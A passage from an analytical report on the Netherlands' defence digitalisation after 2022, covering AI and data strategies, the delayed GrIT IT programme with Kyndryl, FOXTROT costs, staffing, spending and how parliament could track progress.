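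Ollongren accepted the conclusions. She promised more central direction under the Chief of Defence and closer coordination between lawyers, policymakers and the services, but would not say in advance whether new legislation would follow. Six months later, the Ministry of Defence reported that it was collecting cases in which the rules obstructed training and had already solved the first of these within existing law. This somewhat weakens the claim that new powers were necessary, unless the remaining cases were much harder.

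By the time of its 2025–2027 information plan, the Ministry of Defence was working on a readiness law to remove obstacles to training in the information domain. The later defence readiness bill focuses on open-source information, but that should not reassure critics too much, because the LIMC also used public and semi-public sources. The safeguards on how the forces may use the information matter more than whether it is public.

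### Strategies written and systems fielded

After the white paper, the Ministerie van Defensie sent parliament its policy vision on information-driven operations on 4 July 2023. In the accompanying letter, the ministry distinguished three roles for information. It can be a goal, because intelligence helps the forces understand a situation. It can also be a means to support command, or an "effector" that the forces use alongside physical weapons to achieve an effect, including on what people believe.

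The third role goes well beyond better maps and faster reports, and comes closest to the subject that got the LIMC into trouble. The data protection officer received the promised privacy assessment of the vision on 9 June and advised on 28 June that parts of it needed additions. The ministry sent the vision to parliament unchanged six days later. It gave no separate budget, writing that the existing budget and the white paper's money covered the measures.

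A month earlier, parliament had received the Ministerie van Defensie's first AI strategy, the *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*. Its measures fall into four groups: data governance across the ministry, high-quality information technology, investment in knowledge and skills, and a data-driven way of working. These are mostly preconditions for AI and do not themselves give commanders any tools. They make sense, since a model that analyses sensor data is of little use if the data sit in incompatible systems.

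According to an internal note from the Ministerie van Defensie, officials first presented the strategy to the state secretary on 10 October 2022. Comments, briefings and a last round of changes followed, and parliament received it on 8 June 2023, eight months after that first presentation and a year after the white paper. The ministry's *Defensie I-plan Departementaal 2023-2026* then included data science and AI among its IT priorities, alongside information-driven operations.

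The next defence white paper, *Sterk, Slim, Samen* ("Strong, Smart, Together"), came out in 2024. It added urgency and gave more attention to defending Dutch and NATO territory against a technologically advanced opponent. State Secretary Tuinman cited it when he sent parliament a digital transformation strategy on 3 July 2025. In his letter, he summed up the ambition as "combat power through computing power" (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie*, 2025).

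"Data, AI and autonomy" is one of the five priorities in the 2025 strategy. The Ministry of Defence gave it its own chapter, whereas in 2022 AI had received a few sentences in action line 6. The other priorities are communication, the digital foundation, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum, and the ability to adapt. AI also had a small part in the cyber strategy of that October.

There is much less evidence of systems in use. In July 2023 the ministry still wrote in the future tense about software that would show commanders the current situation and their options. It said this would require modern AI techniques and staff who could apply them in a military context. It named no AI system that commanders were already using.

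The systems ministers named in 2022 are weak evidence for the white paper's promises. The forces flew four types of reconnaissance drone, from the small Black Hornet to the MQ-9, but people controlled them remotely. At Oirschot, an army unit for robotics and autonomous systems was developing and testing unmanned ground vehicles with companies and research institutes. Patriot and Goalkeeper were relevant to the debate on autonomous weapons, but both were in service before the white paper.

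Some secrecy is reasonable, particularly at the MIVD, where naming a tool could reveal what it can detect. The MIVD may therefore have made more progress than the strategies suggest. The ministry could publish more about command without much risk, such as how many headquarters have AI-based decision support or how many staff it has trained to use it. Without such figures, it is unclear how far AI had become part of Dutch command processes by December 2026.

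## IT systems, recruitment and actual spending

Sensor data and AI are of little use to a commander without a network to carry the data, people to run that network, and a ministry that can pay for both on time. In 2022 the Dutch armed forces had problems with all three. The white paper said that growth after earlier cuts was already asking a lot of the ministry's people and internal processes, and that some measures started under the cabinet then in office would have no effect until after 2025. The problems with IT turned out to be worse than this.

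### A new IT infrastructure

GrIT is meant to replace the whole ministry's networks, data centres and workplace software. The American company Kyndryl leads the work, and Atos is its most important subcontractor. The programme is older than the white paper. The lower house designated it a "major project", which requires the ministry to report regularly on its progress, and the terms for those reports date from February 2021.

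In the Ministerie van Defensie's *Grensverleggende IT GrIT 8e Voortgangsrapportage*, which covers the second half of 2025, the ministry divides the work into three parts:

- IT for deployed units. Modules of different sizes together form a mobile data centre that units take into the field, into the air or to sea.
- IT for JIVC, the ministry's internal IT company. The core is a private cloud platform, on which the ministry's applications will run and from which users can order computing services automatically.
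- IT for all staff, such as telephony, video calls and chat.

GrIT consists of 43 blocks of work. By the end of 2025 the ministry had finished two and handed them over to its regular IT managers. Sixteen were under construction, eight were in preparation and eleven had not started. The ministry had stopped one block and was carrying out the other five outside the programme. None of these numbers had changed in six months.

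The ministry's overall schedule for GrIT, set in 2024, runs to 2030. It allows two to four years to roll out the main components once they are ready.

Since 2024 the ministry has delivered GrIT in releases of about six months each. The fourth shows where the programme was working and where it was not:

| Planned for the second half of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Third milestone of the private cloud platform | Missed |
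| Wider system for managing IT services | Not started |
| First moves of applications to the new platform | Not started |
| Expansion of the protected core network | Partly done |
| New telephone software for deployed units | Done |
| Links between the field modules and the existing classified system | Partly done |
| Enough production capacity for field modules | Done |

### The delayed cloud platform

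The three failures in the table have one cause, the delay to the cloud platform. The service management system and the applications cannot move to the platform until it works. The ministry attributed the delay to technical additions and to the difficulty of combining new hardware, new GrIT software and its existing systems. It expected the dependent work on service management, security and access control to be at least half a year late, and had not yet worked out the effect on the programme's end date.

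In October 2025 the ministry found that Kyndryl was not making the promised progress, and it later complained that the company had reported the delay late. The ministry demanded a recovery plan and accepted an expanded version in January 2026. Kyndryl would supply more staff and a separate team to make the parts work together. By then, the deputy Chief of Defence had begun meeting one of the company's international executives every three weeks.

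Kyndryl may not have been solely at fault. The consultancy Gartner found the platform's design technically sound, which suggests problems in carrying it out. But the programme's own quality controllers had found essential shortcomings in how it tested and accepted products and in the reliability of its schedules. When they checked again, the programme had not fully made the improvements they proposed. The ministry also drew up measures to strengthen its own contribution.

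There is some reason to think the recovery plan could work. In February 2025 the ministry gave Kyndryl formal notice of default over another block, which controls who may log in to which systems. It withdrew the notice that December because the company carried out a recovery plan to its satisfaction. The first parts of the cloud platform also arrived on schedule in January and February 2026. The ministry still called the next six months the litmus test for the partnership.

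By then, the choice of contractor had also become a political issue. *Kyndryl mag DigiD niet overnemen* (2026), by the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag, describes members of parliament asking why the government kept Kyndryl away from DigiD, the login system for public services, but let it renew the armed forces' digital infrastructure. Separately, Atos's finances were so uncertain in 2024 that the ministry had Kyndryl prepare a plan B, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Vijfde voortgangsrapportage van het programma Grensverleggende IT (GrIT)*. A rescue that July seemed to remove the short-term danger, but the ministry was unsure that it would last.

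The field modules do not depend on the cloud platform, and the ministry prioritised them because they support its "first main task", the defence of Dutch and allied territory. It built eight prototype variants and tested the casings for drops, vibration and dust. In early 2026 the Marechaussee began testing the smallest module in a car, and the navy installed GrIT equipment in a new minehunter, the *Vlissingen*. Trials with the army and air force were to follow.

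These results are better than those for the cloud platform, but the armed forces do not yet have a working system throughout. The Ministerie van Defensie reported enough production capacity to supply 90% of the forces with modules within two years of July 2025. That figure reflects how fast the ministry could build modules, not how many units had received them, and it was still improving the casings after the first tests.

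### What GrIT costs

At the end of 2025 the total budget for GrIT was €3,883.7 million, almost four times the upper limit of the €250 million to €1 billion range in the white paper. The budget includes investment, a reserve for risks, the running costs of the new IT and the upkeep of the old IT. The white paper's range comes from a list of investment projects, so the difference does not mean that the price had quadrupled.

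The total had risen by €42.6 million in six months, or about 1%. Keeping the old IT running and up to date for longer added €51.0 million, which savings elsewhere partly offset. Delay also lowered the planned running costs of the new IT by €34.9 million, since the ministry does not have to pay to run systems it has not yet rolled out.

The ministry insisted that the late cloud platform must not raise the cost of building GrIT. Even if it holds Kyndryl to this, taxpayers still pay for the delay in other ways, including €27.3 million of the extra cost of the old IT, which comes from the ordinary defence budget.

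A 1% rise in half a year does not show that GrIT's finances were getting completely out of hand, as EenVandaag described them. The government's auditors, the ADR, examine the project's finances and the reliability of its progress reports every year. In a letter to parliament on 15 April 2026, the Ministry of Defence wrote that the ADR had found the information in the progress report consistent with the underlying records.

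### FOXTROT

FOXTROT is meant to give units secure communications in the field, and the Ministry of Defence links it to both GrIT and a programme for soldiers' equipment. Its costs are also hard to compare with the plan. The white paper put the first phase at €100 million to €250 million. In a later internal note, the ministry put just one part of the programme, IT infrastructure for platforms, at €471 million in 2025 prices.

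A change in scope probably explains more of the difference than inflation does. The white paper's €250 million was for the first phase only, while the €471 million belongs to a framework agreement under which the ministry orders equipment in successive phases. Even 5% inflation a year for three years would raise €250 million to only about €290 million. The ministry can add to its orders later under the agreement, so the final cost will also depend on how many units it decides to equip.

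### Staff

When the ministers gave their estimate of 6,500 extra posts in August 2022, they were reluctant to predict whether the ministry could fill them. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, they cited the war in Ukraine, the tight labour market and the state of the economy. They expected an agreement on pay and conditions signed that July to help, but said further measures were necessary.

Creating extra posts does not always bring in extra staff. The ministers explained that new Marechaussee squadrons would combine new permanent posts with reservists and people whose main job was elsewhere in the service. This may be sensible for a unit needed only occasionally, but it works less well for IT, where the same specialists have to keep old systems running while they help build the new ones.

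GrIT illustrates the staffing problem. At the end of 2022 the ministry's chief information officer reviewed the programme and recommended improvements. Three years later, two of the recommendations were still open. They required JIVC to secure enough specialists and to draw up a multi-year staffing plan that took account of the large programmes.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence reported no significant bottlenecks in assigning its own staff to GrIT in the second half of 2025. It had solved earlier conflicts between projects, although people who could work on highly classified systems still needed careful scheduling. A staff shortage was therefore probably not the main cause of the cloud platform's delay, but the delay made the shortage worse because JIVC had to put extra work into systems that GrIT should have been replacing.

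New equipment also creates permanent work. For FOXTROT, the Ministerie van Defensie expected to need about 30 extra posts for support and maintenance, centrally and in operational units. It planned to train existing staff or recruit from outside. Thirty posts are few compared with 6,500, but they require some of the same technical skills that the ministry also needs for GrIT and the cyber units.

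### Spending and money carried over

Underspending is budget that parliament grants for a year but the ministry does not spend that year. This can happen on large projects even when nothing is cancelled. The ministry may sign a contract in one year and pay the supplier over several later years, and if the supplier misses a milestone, the payment for it may also be delayed. The defence equipment fund's carry-over rule preserves the project's budget, but it does not speed up delivery or offset rising prices.

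According to GrIT's accounts for 2025, the ministry entered into €283.2 million of new commitments and paid €251.5 million. Commitments it still had to pay rose from €384.8 million to €416.5 million. The increase consists of bills that are not yet due, so it is not in itself underspending, but later budgets will have to cover a large part of the programme's contracts.

Elsewhere in the same document, the Ministerie van Defensie gives a second total for 2025 payments of €243.2 million, which differs from the first by €8.3 million. On either figure, just under a third went to building the new IT and the rest to services already in operation.

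It would be wrong to subtract these payments from the €918 million that the white paper planned for action line 6 in 2025. GrIT already existed in 2021, so some of its money predates the plan, and action line 6 also covers intelligence, sensors and cyber. GrIT's budget also grew partly because of indexation, the adjustment for rising prices, which makes a simple comparison with the 2022 plans even less reliable.

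Later decisions also gave the ministry much more to buy. In May 2026 it had 111 large equipment and IT projects under study or in progress, 27 more than a year earlier, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Defensie. The state secretary presented the increase as preparation for the first main task, and acknowledged that some projects were delayed for various reasons. An increase of about a third in one year is a lot for any purchasing organisation, and digital projects have to compete with the others for buyers, engineers and technicians.

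### What parliament could check

Parliament was to track the white paper's progress through the budget, the annual report and separate reports on staff, readiness and projects. In the white paper's annex on reporting, the Dutch Ministry of Defence linked the staff report to the action lines on support and on the ministry as an employer, but not to action line 6. This omission was strange because the plans depended heavily on scarce specialists. Only the readiness theme, which had its own report, applied to all six lines.

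The latest yearly projects overview, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Defensie Projectenoverzicht 2026* (2026), has seven entries under IT: FOXTROT, three training systems, two electronic warfare projects and the joint maritime operations centre with Belgium. GrIT, the largest IT project in the white paper, is not included because the overview covers only equipment and IT that belongs to weapon systems. Members of parliament have to follow GrIT through its separate progress reports.

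Smaller projects are harder to follow because the overview starts at €50 million (Ministerie van Defensie (2026)), whereas the white paper's list started at €25 million. A project such as the marines' cyber and electromagnetic capability could therefore be left out. For commercially sensitive projects, the ministry publishes only a price range, and it sends parliament a confidential annex with the overview (Ministerie van Defensie (2026)).

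The ministry was to schedule its planned evaluations of the IT foundation and information-driven operations in an agenda published with the budget each September, then combine the findings and send them to parliament. This would be more useful than a list of projects, because an evaluation can show whether commanders get better information as well as whether the equipment has arrived.

The AcICT, the government's IT advisory body, examined another defence project, Keystone, in 2025. The Ministry of Defence sent parliament the report that July and its own response in October. Both documents were confidential, so members could read the criticism but could not discuss its details in public.

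The Ministerie van Defensie also now publishes less about GrIT's risks. Its *Zevende voortgangsrapportage van het programma Grensverleggende IT (GrIT)*, on the first half of 2025, has about three pages on the main risks. In the eighth report, the ministry moved its assessment of their likelihood and impact to a confidential annex and wrote publicly only that the nine risks had generally increased. There may be good security or commercial reasons for the change, but it came in the same half-year as the programme's most serious delay.

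Members of parliament have kept asking for more complete information. In January 2026 they debated the ministry's IT portfolio strategy together with its cyber strategy, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. In June the Defence committee requested an overview of IT infrastructure projects. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Reactie op verzoek commissie over IT-infrastructuur overzicht van projecten en programma’s* (2026), sent in reply on 30 September, covers projects both inside and outside GrIT, which the yearly projects overview does not. On the same day parliament received the Ministerie van Defensie's *Negende voortgangsrapportage programma Grensverleggende IT (GrIT)* (2026), which covers the first seven months of 2026.
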